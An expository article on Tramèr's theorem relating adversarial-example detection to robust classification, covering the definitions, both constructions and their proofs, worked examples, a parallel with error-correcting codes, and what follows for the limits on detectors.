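# Detecting adversarial examples and classifying them: how hard one is compared with the other, and what follows for defences

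## Adversarial examples, classifiers and detectors

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier labels it wrongly. In images, the alteration is usually too small for a person to notice. Since about 2013, researchers have mainly tried either to train classifiers that label altered inputs correctly or to build detectors that can refuse to label suspicious inputs. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022), Florian Tramèr proved that detection is much closer in difficulty to classification than many had assumed, at least if computing time is unlimited.

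The best-known adversarial image comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), reprints it in three panels: a clean picture of a panda, the perturbation, and the altered picture, which the classifier labels a gibbon. The classifier was GoogLeNet, a neural network for recognising photographs. To find the perturbation, Goodfellow and colleagues took the network's loss J, a number that grows as the output moves away from the true label y, and computed for every number in the image x whether raising it would raise the loss. They then moved each number by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

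x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

θ stands for the network's parameters and x̂ for the altered image. In the panda picture, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record on the scale GoogLeNet used.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect to the number of inputs. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m and every input value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changes that are invisible one by one can add up to a large change in the output. The explanation is not settled. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) report an objection by Tanay and Griffin, who point out that the unit's unperturbed sum also grows with n.

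### Distances between inputs

To make "slightly" exact, researchers fix a distance d between inputs and a radius ε, the largest distance by which the attacker may move an input. A digital colour image is a list of numbers: each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each a whole number from 0 to 255, which experimenters commonly rescale to run from 0 to 1. Let z be the list of differences between the original image and the altered one. The two distances that matter most here are

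ℓ∞ distance = max |zᵢ|

ℓ2 distance = √(Σ zᵢ²)

The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single colour value, and the ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean distance. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, about 3 per cent of the range.

An ℓ2 radius limits the combined change to all the values in an image. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tests one defence at an ℓ2 radius of 128/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values. Within the 128/255 radius, an attacker can shift a single value by 128 steps and leave the rest alone, or shift all 3,072 by about 2.3 steps each. Moving every value by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, so a radius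 is hard to interpret without knowing which distance it refers to.

Both distances stand in for human judgement, which is hard to model, as Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) note in *Feature Squeezing*. The size of change that counts as small also depends on the images. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because each pixel is roughly ink or no ink and people can still read the digits after such a change. The definitions below assume that the true label stays the same everywhere within the radius.

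### Three measures of error

From here on, a classifier is a function that gives every input a label, and a detector is a function that either labels an input or rejects it, with rejection written as ⊥. Tramèr measures their errors with three quantities. In the formulas, D is the distribution of inputs x and their true labels y, E is the average over D, and 1{A} is 1 if A holds and 0 otherwise.

Clean risk applies to classifiers and detectors alike:

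R(f) = E[ 1{f(x) ≠ y} ]

Clean error is the error rate on unperturbed inputs. It counts each clean input that a detector rejects as an error, because the rejection output ⊥ is never the true label.

Robust risk applies to classifiers:

R_adv^ε(f) = E[ max over x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{f(x̂) ≠ y} ]

Robust risk is the share of inputs for which at least one perturbation within the radius causes a classification error. The unperturbed input x also lies within the radius, so robust risk is never lower than clean risk. Robust accuracy is one minus robust risk.

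The gap between the two risks can be enormous. Pang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, and it classified 95.36 per cent of clean test images correctly but only 0.22 per cent under a ten-step gradient attack. With adversarial training, in which the network learns from images perturbed against it during training, accuracy was 82.67 per cent on clean images and 53.58 per cent under the attack. Accuracy under attack can still overstate robustness, because an attack may fail to find a damaging perturbation that exists. The error rate under attack is therefore only a lower bound on robust risk.

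Robust risk with detection is the corresponding measure for detectors:

R_adv-det^ε(f) = E[ max over x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{f(x) ≠ y or f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥}} ]

An input counts towards robust risk with detection if the detector mislabels or rejects it when clean, or if the detector accepts and mislabels some perturbed version within the radius. Suppose that, out of 100 test images, a detector mislabels 5 and rejects another 3 when they are clean. For 12 more, which it labels correctly when clean, an attacker can find a perturbation within the radius that the detector accepts and mislabels. Its clean risk is 8 per cent (5 + 3), and its robust risk with detection is 20 per cent (8 + 12).

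Two extreme detectors show why the definition has both conditions. A detector that rejects everything never accepts a wrong label, so the second condition alone would give it a risk of 0. But it also rejects every clean input, so its clean risk and its robust risk with detection are both 1. A detector that rejects nothing never outputs ⊥, so the second condition reduces to f(x̂) ≠ y. The first condition then adds nothing, since x is one of the points within the radius, and robust risk with detection equals ordinary robust risk.

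Any classifier is therefore a detector that never rejects, so the best detector at a given radius does at least as well as the best classifier at that radius. The open question is how much better it can do. The definition favours detectors in one respect, because it does not count rejecting a perturbed input as an error, even if the perturbation is a hundredth of the radius and would not have caused a misclassification.

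### Alarms and unusual inputs

Many papers use "detector" differently, to mean a separate system that gives a yes or no on whether an input is adversarial and leaves the labelling to another system. Metzen and colleagues built one by attaching a small network to a trained classifier, freezing the classifier, and training the small network to tell clean images from images that a particular attack had altered. The small network outputs a probability that the input is adversarial. Researchers usually evaluate such detectors by their false-positive rate, the share of clean inputs they flag, and their false-negative rate, the share of adversarial inputs they miss.

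An alarm and a classifier together make a detector in Tramèr's sense. It outputs ⊥ if the alarm goes off and the classifier's label otherwise. The two alarm rates do not determine its robust risk. They leave out the classifier's mistakes on clean inputs that pass the alarm. They also cover only the adversarial examples the experimenters generated, whereas robust risk with detection depends on the worst perturbation within a stated radius.

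Xu and colleagues built an alarm that compares a network's output on an image with its output on simplified copies, which have fewer colour levels or some smoothing, and goes off if the outputs differ by more than a threshold. They set the threshold so that about 5 per cent of legitimate images would exceed it, and reported that the alarm caught 98 per cent of successful adversarial examples on MNIST and 85 per cent on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The CIFAR-10 figure pools eleven attack settings, which use different distances and different amounts of change. The alarm caught every successful example in several of these settings, but only 21 per cent of those made with the one-step method behind the panda picture. An attacker who could choose the setting would not do so at random, so the 85 per cent is a poor guide to the worst case. When an evaluation gives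 both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate for worst-case attacks at one radius, Tramèr adds them to the classifier's clean risk to get an upper bound on robust risk with detection, since every failure falls under at least one of the three.

Some early proposals fit Tramèr's definition without conversion. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, gave a classifier one extra class and trained it to put adversarial inputs there, so that class serves as ⊥. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, similarly require a network either to classify an adversarial input correctly or to assign it to an "abstain" class.

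A detector in this sense succeeds if it labels a manipulated image of a panda "panda", even if it doesn't recognise the tampering. Pang and colleagues argue that rejection rules should target the inputs a network would misclassify, rather than all manipulated inputs, because adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 classify more than half of adversarial inputs correctly.

Out-of-distribution detection is another problem, in which the aim is to reject inputs that belong to none of the classes, whether or not anyone has attacked them. An example is a handwritten digit submitted to a classifier of animals and vehicles. The three risks do not cover such inputs, because every x in the formulas comes from D and has a true label. A system that is good at rejecting these inputs may still accept an altered image of a panda and classify it as a gibbon.

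### Why detection looked easier

The belief that detection is easier than classification is partly correct. At the same perturbation radius, a detector can do no worse than a classifier, and intuitively its task is easier, because it can flag an image as suspicious without working out what the image showed before the attack. The failure of most attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly also encouraged the belief. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe researchers turning to detection because of that difficulty, and count ten detection schemes in seven papers from about a single year.

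Another argument was statistical, and Grosse and colleagues put it most explicitly. They reasoned that a classifier would get adversarial examples right if they followed the same distribution as its training data. Since it gets them wrong, the distributions must differ, and a statistical test with enough samples can detect the difference. Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, used a similar idea with statistics from inside the network, and found that a detector trained on one kind of attack also caught another.

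The argument proves less than it seems to. Detecting a difference between two distributions may take many samples. Grosse and colleagues' test needed batches of around 50 inputs, so they added the extra class to judge single inputs. A more serious problem is that the difference is between clean data and the output of a particular attack. An attacker who knows the test can search for wrongly labelled inputs that pass it, and the argument does not rule out such inputs. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten schemes with searches of this kind.

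Not everyone expected detection to be easy. Metzen and colleagues wrote that training a detector might seem very difficult because the perturbations are so small, and they presented their success as a surprise. Others wanted detection mainly for its practical uses. Xu and colleagues imagined a drone that flies back to base when it detects an attack, and an online service that identifies malicious customers from their failed attacks.

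Tramèr cites three papers for the view that detection is easier than classification: those of Xu and colleagues, of Pang and colleagues, and *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, by Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter. Sheikholeslami and colleagues grant that detection "may intuitively seem easier" but add that practice had not borne this out. Pang and colleagues knew of Tramèr's argument and still held that training their rejector, which estimates how much probability the classifier gives to the true label, could be easier than learning a robust classifier. They recast learning it, to a tolerance of 0.1, as a classification problem with 20 classes, and guessed from results on similar data that 70 to 90 per cent of test inputs would fall within the tolerance. That estimate is for single inputs. For a rejector that must stay within tolerance at every point inside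 the radius, their guide is the performance of certified defences, whose robustness on a given input can be proved, so the comparison again depends on how hard robust classification is.

### Tramèr's puzzle

Tramèr opens his paper with two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier with a claimed robust accuracy of 90 per cent at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. Defence B is a detector with the same claimed robust accuracy at 8/255. For a detector, this means that for nine images in ten, it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every perturbed version within that radius. Which claim is more credible?

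Defence A would be a breakthrough, and reviewers would immediately be suspicious of it. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79 per cent at 4/255, eleven points lower. That classifier used adversarial training, which he calls the only empirical defence to have stood the test of time.

It is harder to judge how surprising Defence B's claim is. Detection had no comparable record, and later attacks had broken most of the detectors that might have supplied one. Anyone who thinks detection is the easier task will find 90 per cent less surprising for B than for A. But B has to withstand perturbations twice as large. Whether the option to reject inputs makes up for the doubled radius depends on how large an increase in radius that option can offset, which Tramèr's theorem establishes.

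## How a robust detector yields a robust classifier at half the radius

Defence B's claim turns out to imply Defence A's. Anyone who has B's detector can construct from it a classifier with at least the same robust accuracy at half the radius, although the classifier is far too slow to use. Tramèr proved that this works for any detector and any distance that is a metric. A metric is zero only between identical points, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality:

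d(x, z) ≤ d(x, w) + d(w, z)

The distance from x to z is at most the distance from x to w plus the distance from w to z. This holds for both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances because they are metrics.

The result is Theorem 4 in Tramèr's paper. From any detector f, one can build a classifier g such that

R_adv^{ε/2}(g) ≤ R_adv-det^ε(f)

The robust risk of g at ε/2 is no higher than f's robust risk with detection at ε, and its clean risk is no higher than f's, R(g) ≤ R(f). The detector in the earlier example of 100 test images would yield a classifier with a clean risk of at most 8 per cent and a robust risk of at most 20 per cent at half the radius. Conversely, a robust classifier at ε/2 yields a robust detector at ε.

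### The construction

The classifier g receives an input x̂, which may be clean or altered. It does not know the original input x or the true label y. It knows only ε and can run f on any input it likes. It works as follows:

1. Run f on x̂. If f accepts, output the label that f gives.
2. If f rejects, search all points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f accepts, and output the label that f gives to that point.
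3. If there is no such point, guess.

If the attacker moved the original by at most ε/2, the original is in the region that g searches. The search may stop at a different point, but the proof shows that g still returns the correct label. The construction requires no retraining, new data or assumptions about how f works inside.

### The proof

Take a clean input x with true label y, and suppose that x does not count towards the robust risk with detection of f at ε. By the definition of that risk, two things are true:

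(a) f(x) = y.
(b) For every x′ within ε of x, f(x′) is either y or ⊥.

Now let the attacker move x to some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε/2. There are two cases.

If f accepts x̂, it must label it y by (b), because x̂ is within ε of x. So g outputs y.

Suppose instead that f rejects x̂. Then g searches the points within ε/2 of x̂. The original x is one of them, and f accepts x by (a), so the search cannot come back empty. Call the point it finds x′. By the triangle inequality,

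d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so (b) applies to x′ as well. Since f accepts x′, its label for x′ must be y, and g again outputs y.

So g is correct at every point within ε/2 of x and never guesses there. Every input that counts towards the robust risk of g at ε/2 therefore also counts towards the robust risk with detection of f at ε, and averaging over the distribution gives the theorem. The bound on clean risk follows from step 1, because g returns f's label wherever f accepts and so correctly labels every clean input that f does.

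Both premises are necessary. A detector that rejects everything satisfies (b) but not (a), and the search finds nothing, so g can only output an arbitrary label. Without the triangle inequality, x′ could lie more than ε from x, where f may accept inputs and misclassify them.

The factor of two comes from two conditions in the proof. Let the attacker move x by up to r, and let g search up to a distance s. The search is certain to reach x only if s is at least r. The point it finds is certain to lie within ε of x only if r + s is at most ε. Together these give 2r ≤ ε, so the largest radius the argument can cover is ε/2, with s also equal to ε/2.

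The classifier g can do better than the bound. Rejecting a clean input counts as an error for f, but g then searches nearby and may find the right label.

### An example on the real line

Suppose inputs are single numbers, with every clean input of class A at 0 and every clean input of class B at 1. A detector accepts numbers from −0.1 to 0.1 as A and those from 0.9 to 1.1 as B, and rejects everything else. An attacker can move an input by at most ε = 0.8. Starting from 0, the attacker can get up to 0.8, which is below the region accepted as B, and starting from 1, the attacker can get down to 0.2, which is above the region accepted as A. The detector's robust risk with detection at 0.8 is therefore 0.

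The theorem gives a classifier with robust risk 0 at radius 0.4. The detector rejects all three inputs below, so the classifier has to search a distance of 0.4 in each direction.

| Input | Region searched | Accepted points in the region | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.1, as A | A |
| 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.0, as B | B |
| 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1, as A, and 0.9, as B | A or B |

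An attacker with a radius of 0.4 can reach the point 0.4 only from class A and the point 0.6 only from class B, and the classifier labels both correctly. At 0.5, the classifier's search can reach accepted points with either label, so the output depends on which one it finds first. This does not contradict the theorem, because an attacker with a radius of 0.4 cannot reach 0.5 from either class.

The result depends on how far the classifier searches. If it searched a distance of 0.6 from the input 0.4, it would cover −0.2 to 1.0 and might return B. If it searched only 0.2, it would cover 0.2 to 0.6, find nothing and have to guess.

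An attacker with a radius of 0.5 can move an input of either class to the point 0.5. Whichever label a classifier gives there is wrong for one of the classes, so no classifier is robust for both classes at that radius. A detector can reject 0.5 instead, and one that accepts only the exact numbers 0 and 1 is robust at every radius below 1. The factor of one half in the theorem therefore cannot be improved in general. If the factor were 0.6, a detector robust at 0.9 would yield a classifier robust at 0.54, which is impossible here.

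### The parallel with error-correcting codes

Engineers have long known a similar relation between detecting and correcting errors in messages. A code is a list of permitted strings of bits, called codewords. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ, and a code's minimum distance m is the smallest Hamming distance between any two of its codewords. The code can detect up to m − 1 errors, because flipping fewer than m bits cannot turn one codeword into another. It can correct up to (m − 1)/2 errors, rounded down, if the receiver replaces each string with the nearest codeword.

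The code with codewords 000 and 111 has a minimum distance of 3, so it detects two errors and corrects one. If the sender transmits 000 and noise flips one bit to give 100, the nearest codeword is 000 and the correction succeeds. If noise flips two bits to give 110, the receiver still detects an error because 110 is not a codeword. But the nearest codeword is now 111, so correcting the error gives the wrong message.

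Clean inputs correspond to codewords, the attacker's changes to flipped bits, and ⊥ to the receiver rejecting a string. Hamming distance is a metric, so Theorem 4 applies directly to codes. Setting ε = m − 1 gives correction of up to (m − 1)/2 flipped bits, which is the classical result after rounding down to a whole number.

The construction differs from an error-correcting code in three ways. A code's designer chooses codewords that are far apart, but nobody chooses the distance between pictures of cats and pictures of dogs. A receiver has the full list of codewords, whereas g can learn about clean inputs only by running f, which may accept many inputs that are not clean and reject some that are. Theorem 4 covers only inputs on which f is robust, while a code's guarantee covers every message.

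### How far apart the classes must be

The distance between classes limits detectors much as the distance between codewords limits error detection in coding. Take two clean inputs within ε of each other, x₁ with label y₁ and x₂ with a different label y₂. To be robust at x₁, a detector must label x₂ as y₁ or reject it, because an attacker can move x₁ to x₂. To be robust at x₂, it must accept x₂ with the label y₂. It cannot do both, so at least one of the two inputs counts towards its robust risk with detection.

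The argument holds for every detector, regardless of its design or computing time. It also gives a quick lower bound on risk. If a test set of 100 images contains five separate pairs from different classes, with the two images in each pair no more than ε apart, then every detector fails on at least five images, and its robust risk with detection on that set is at least 5 per cent.

Under the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance, a robust classifier needs inputs from different classes to be twice as far apart as a robust detector does. If x₁ and x₂ belong to different classes and are within 2ε of each other, the point halfway between them is within ε of both. A classifier has to give that point a single label, so it fails on at least one of the two inputs.

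Separation also guarantees that a robust detector exists. If clean inputs of different classes are always more than ε apart, a detector that accepts every clean input with its true label and rejects everything else has a robust risk with detection of 0. But finding such a detector is much harder, because a training set contains only some of the clean inputs, and a detector that accepted only those would reject nearly every new clean image.

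### Limits for classifiers become limits for detectors

Some theorems put a lower bound on the robust risk of every classifier, however slow. Theorem 4 turns each of them into a bound for detectors. Suppose that every classifier has a robust risk of at least β at radius ε. If some detector had a robust risk with detection below β at 2ε, the construction would turn it into a classifier with a robust risk below β at ε, which is impossible. Therefore:

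if R_adv^ε(g) ≥ β for every classifier g, then R_adv-det^{2ε}(f) ≥ β for every detector f.

The original bound has to cover slow classifiers because the construction produces a slow one.

If every classifier has at least a certain robust risk at radius ε, every detector has at least that risk at radius 2ε, but the text of Tramèr's paper prints ε/2 instead. The printed rule is false in general. In the example on the real line, with classes A and B equally common, every classifier has a robust risk of at least one half at radius 0.5. Every detector therefore has a risk of at least one half at radius 1, which agrees with the separation requirement. The printed rule would give the same bound at radius 0.25, where the detector in the example has a risk of 0. The misprint is in the version of 16 June 2022, which was still the latest in the preprint's listing in October 2025. It does not affect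 Theorem 4 or its proof.

#### Clean accuracy and robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a distribution on which high clean accuracy rules out high robust accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of k weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. A single weak feature is a poor predictor of the label, but the average of all of them is a very good one. With k = 10,000 and η = 0.06, the average has mean 0.06y and standard deviation 0.01.

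An ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 2η can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature, so that all of them point to the wrong label. Tsipras and colleagues proved that at this radius a classifier with a clean risk of at most δ has a robust accuracy of at most

p δ / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is right on 99 per cent of clean inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19 per cent. One that uses only the strong feature is right 95 per cent of the time, with or without an attack.

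Theorem 4 extends this limit to detectors at 4η. The bound on clean risk matters because the classifier built from an accurate detector must also be accurate. A detector with a clean risk of 1 per cent therefore has a robust accuracy with detection of at most 19 per cent at 4η.

On this distribution, a direct argument gives the same limit at 2η. Take an input with label +1 whose strong feature is correct. After the attack, its strong feature still points to +1 and its weak features point to −1. The 5 per cent of clean inputs with label −1 whose strong feature is wrong look exactly the same. A detector with a clean risk of 1 per cent can reject or mislabel at most a fifth of these clean inputs, even if it makes all its errors on them. It must accept the rest as −1, so it also accepts at least four-fifths of the attacked inputs as −1, which is the wrong label. This is a statistical form of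 the separation requirement, because the detector cannot reject the attacked inputs without also rejecting clean ones.

The limit disappears at η. Suppose a detector labels inputs by the sign of the average of the weak features and rejects those whose average is between −0.03 and 0.03. With a radius of 0.06, an attacker can shift the average of a typical input of label +1 from 0.06 to 0, where the detector rejects it. The attack succeeds only if the average started at 0.03 or below, three standard deviations below its mean, so the robust risk with detection is about 0.13 per cent. Halving the radius, as the printed rule does, would put the trade-off at η and cap this detector's robust accuracy at less than 3 per cent, although its actual robust accuracy is above 99.8 per cent.

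It is unclear how closely photographs resemble this distribution. Tsipras and colleagues found that clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.20 per cent with ordinary training to 79.57 per cent with adversarial training at 8/255. But a drop under one training method does not show that every classifier faces the trade-off. A later paper, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), concludes that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification. Its argument that classifiers can be both accurate and robust depends on the datasets being representative of the distributions they were drawn from.

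#### Training data

Even where a robust classifier exists, finding it may take a lot of data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes of inputs, where each input has k values. Each class forms a round cloud of normally distributed points, one centred on θ and the other on −θ. The learner has to estimate θ from n labelled examples. Schmidt and colleagues let the width of the clouds grow in proportion to k^{1/4}, which leaves the classes far enough apart that the learner needs only one example to find a classifier with a clean risk of at most 1 per cent.

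Robustness takes many more examples. For an ℓ∞ attacker with radius ε, Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning algorithm has an expected robust risk of almost one half, no better than always giving the same label, if

n ≤ c ε² √k / log k

where c is a constant. They also showed that a number of examples proportional to ε²√k is enough for a robust risk of 1 per cent, provided that ε is at most 1/4 and not extremely small. For a fixed ε, the amount of data required therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values.

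The lower bound carries over because the construction uses no data of its own. An algorithm that learns a detector from n examples, followed by the construction, is an algorithm that learns a classifier from the same n examples. To be robust at ε, the detector must yield a classifier robust at ε/2, and putting ε/2 into the bound divides it by four. So every algorithm for learning detectors has an expected robust risk with detection of almost one half at ε if

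n ≤ c ε² √k / (4 log k)

Conversely, a classifier is a detector that never rejects, so any amount of data that suffices for a robust classifier also suffices for a robust detector. On this distribution, the option to reject can reduce the data requirement by at most a constant factor times log k. The log k factor was already a gap between the two bounds for classifiers.

Schmidt and colleagues have another lower bound, for inputs made up of +1s and −1s, that does not carry over. It applies only to linear classifiers, which label an input by the sign of a weighted sum, and the construction generally produces a nonlinear classifier. On this distribution of inputs, a classifier that first rounds every value to +1 or −1 needs no more data for robustness than for clean accuracy.

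#### Conflicts between kinds of perturbation

A classifier may also have to withstand more than one kind of attack. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, used the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues and let the attacker choose between two attacks for each input. The attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, which is enough to reverse the weak features, or make changes within an ℓ1 radius of 2, which is enough to flip the strong feature. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes.

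The average of any classifier's robust risks against the two attacks is provably at least one half. This is because reversing the weak features of inputs with label +1 gives the same distribution as flipping the strong feature of inputs with label −1, so any classifier is wrong on one group as often as it is right on the other.

At these radii, a detector can avoid the conflict by rejecting every input whose strong feature disagrees with the average of its weak features. Either attack alone creates such a disagreement. With the values used above, the detector's robust risk with detection is about 5 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from clean inputs whose strong feature is wrong.

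Theorem 4 still gives a limit for detectors, but against a stronger attacker. We can define the distance between two inputs as the smallest number of moves needed to get from one to the other, where a move is a change of either kind within its limit. This is a metric because every move is reversible and joining two routes end to end gives another route. Tramèr and Boneh's result covers classifiers at a distance of one move, so for every detector, the robust risk with detection is at least one half against an attacker who can make two moves. Such an attacker can reverse the weak features and then flip the strong one, making the input look just like a clean input of the opposite class.

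Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against several kinds of perturbation at once. These networks usually had 5 to 10 percentage points more error than networks trained against a single kind. We can't use Theorem 4 to derive a limit on detectors from this result, because it covers particular networks and training methods and doesn't bound the error of every classifier.

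## How a robust classifier yields a detector at twice the radius

By Theorem 4, no detector at radius ε can have a lower robust risk with detection than the best classifier's robust risk at ε/2. Theorem 5 in Tramèr's paper shows that detectors can reach this limit. From any classifier g, one can build a detector f such that

R_adv-det^ε(f) ≤ R_adv^{ε/2}(g)

Anyone with Defence A, which has a robust accuracy of 90 per cent at 4/255, could therefore build a detector that matches the 90 per cent at 8/255 claimed for Defence B. The construction needs no retraining, but it is generally too slow to run because it again involves searching a whole region around the input.

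### The construction and its proof

The detector f receives an input x̂, which may be clean or altered, and works as follows:

1. Run g on x̂ and note the label.
2. Search all points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that g labels differently.
3. If there is such a point, reject x̂. Otherwise, output the label from step 1.

So f accepts an input only if g gives the same label to everything within ε/2 of it.

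If g is robust at radius ε/2 on a clean input x with true label y, then g labels every point within ε/2 of x as y. The search around x therefore finds no other label, so f accepts x and labels it correctly.

Now let the attacker move x to some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε, and suppose that f accepts x̂ with the label ŷ. Consider the point halfway between them, m = (x + x̂)/2. Its distance from each is

d(x, m) = d(x̂, m) = d(x, x̂)/2 ≤ ε/2

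Since m is within ε/2 of x, g labels it y. Since m is also within ε/2 of x̂, and f accepted x̂, g labels it ŷ. g gives each point only one label, so ŷ = y. The detector therefore either rejects x̂ or labels it correctly, and averaging over the distribution gives the theorem.

Unlike the proof of Theorem 4, which used the triangle inequality, this proof needs a point halfway between any two inputs. Tramèr states Theorem 5 for any metric, but some metrics don't guarantee such a point. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances do, because halving the difference in every coordinate halves the distance.

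In the example on the real line, clean inputs of class A are at 0 and those of class B are at 1. Let g label numbers below 0.5 as A and all others as B. Then g is robust for both classes at radius 0.4. For ε = 0.8, the detector built from g searches up to 0.4 in each direction for a change in g's label. It accepts a number as A if it is below 0.1 and as B if it is at least 0.9, and it rejects everything in between. These boundaries are essentially those of the earlier detector. The only real difference is that the new detector also accepts numbers far outside the range of the clean inputs, such as −5 and 12, because g's label does not change within 0.4 of them.

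### The best detector and the best classifier

Theorem 4 turns detectors into classifiers without raising the risk, and Theorem 5 does the same in the other direction. For any distribution of inputs, and any distance with halfway points, it follows that

lowest R_adv-det^ε(f) over all detectors f = lowest R_adv^{ε/2}(g) over all classifiers g

With unlimited computing time, the option to reject lowers the best attainable risk at radius ε from that of the best classifier at ε to that of the best classifier at ε/2. The benefit therefore depends on how much harder classification is at ε than at ε/2, and it is small if the best classifiers do almost as well at both radii. In an example on the real line with two equally common classes, the lowest robust risk of any classifier is one half at radius 0.8 and 0 at radius 0.4, so the option to reject lowers the best attainable risk at 0.8 from one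 half to 0.

Neither construction uses training data, so the same relation holds for what an algorithm can learn from a fixed number of examples. On the distribution that Schmidt and colleagues study, the number of examples that suffices for a robust classifier grows with ε². A classifier robust at radius ε/2 yields a detector robust at radius ε, so a quarter as many examples are enough for the detector, within the range of radii that their theorem covers.

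### The cost in clean accuracy

The two constructions treat clean inputs differently. In Theorem 4, the new classifier is right on every clean input that the detector labels correctly. In Theorem 5, the new detector rejects some clean inputs that the classifier labels correctly, namely those with another label somewhere within ε/2. It labels a clean input correctly exactly when g is robust there, which gives

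R(f) = R_adv-det^ε(f) = R_adv^{ε/2}(g)

The detector's clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. An attacker with radius ε can't reduce the detector's accuracy any further, because every input that counts as an error under attack already counts as one when clean.

Building a detector this way can greatly reduce accuracy on clean images. The adversarially trained network of Pang and colleagues labels 82.67 per cent of them correctly, but a detector built from it that searches the same radius as their attack would label at most 53.58 per cent correctly.

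A better construction could not always avoid this. Suppose that 90 per cent of clean inputs are of class A and lie at 0, and the other 10 per cent are of class B and lie at 0.7. A classifier that labels inputs up to 0.4 as A and larger ones as B makes no mistakes on clean inputs. Its robust risk at radius 0.4 is 10 per cent, because an attacker can move class B to 0.3. Theorem 5 gives a detector that has a robust risk of 10 per cent at radius 0.8 but rejects all clean inputs of class B. Any detector with a clean risk below 10 per cent must label both classes correctly when clean. At radius 0.8 its robust risk with detection is then 100 per cent, because an attacker can move either class exactly onto the other.

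Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, derive a more general trade-off for problems with two classes. Under their own measures of performance with and without an attacker, a classifier that can abstain can become more robust only by doing worse on unperturbed inputs, whichever region it abstains in. They also observe the trade-off numerically on MNIST, which has ten classes.

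A shorter search trades some robustness for clean accuracy. If the detector searches only up to a distance s ≤ ε/2, it labels a clean input correctly whenever g is robust there at radius s, so its clean risk is R_adv^s(g). The proof still works for inputs on which g is robust at radius ε − s, if m is a point on the line between x and x̂ that is within ε − s of x and within s of x̂. The robust risk with detection at ε is therefore at most R_adv^{ε−s}(g). At s = 0 the detector never rejects and is the same as g, and s = ε/2 gives Theorem 5.

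### Certified classifiers as detectors

The slow step is the search for a differently labelled point. A certified classifier can replace this search with a calculation that proves, for some inputs, that no such point exists. The detector then accepts an input if the calculation certifies its label at radius ε/2 and rejects it otherwise. Tramèr points out that this idea was already implicit in Wong and Kolter's 2018 work on provable defences.

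One common method of certification is interval bound propagation. It starts from the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take within the radius, and works out a lowest and highest possible value for every unit in the network, layer by layer. Suppose that a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds b. If the centres of the input intervals are μ and their half-widths are ρ, the outputs lie between

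Wμ + b − |W|ρ and Wμ + b + |W|ρ

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. At the last layer, the calculation gives a lower bound on the margin between the score of the predicted label and that of each other label. If all these bounds are positive, no perturbation within the radius can change the label.

The bounds are safe but often loose. Suppose two units both copy an input value that the attacker can move by up to r, and the margin is 1 plus the first unit minus the second. The copies cancel, so the margin is always 1. But the interval calculation bounds each unit separately, so it combines the first unit's lowest value with the second's highest and gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r. For r = 0.6 the bound is −0.2, so certification fails even though no perturbation changes the label.

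A detector built on such bounds rejects more inputs than the exact construction would. The extra rejections do not weaken its protection against attack, because the proof requires only that g's label is constant around every input the detector accepts. They do again lower its accuracy on clean inputs. The detector's clean accuracy and its robust accuracy with detection at ε both equal the classifier's certified accuracy at ε/2, the share of test inputs it labels correctly with a certificate.

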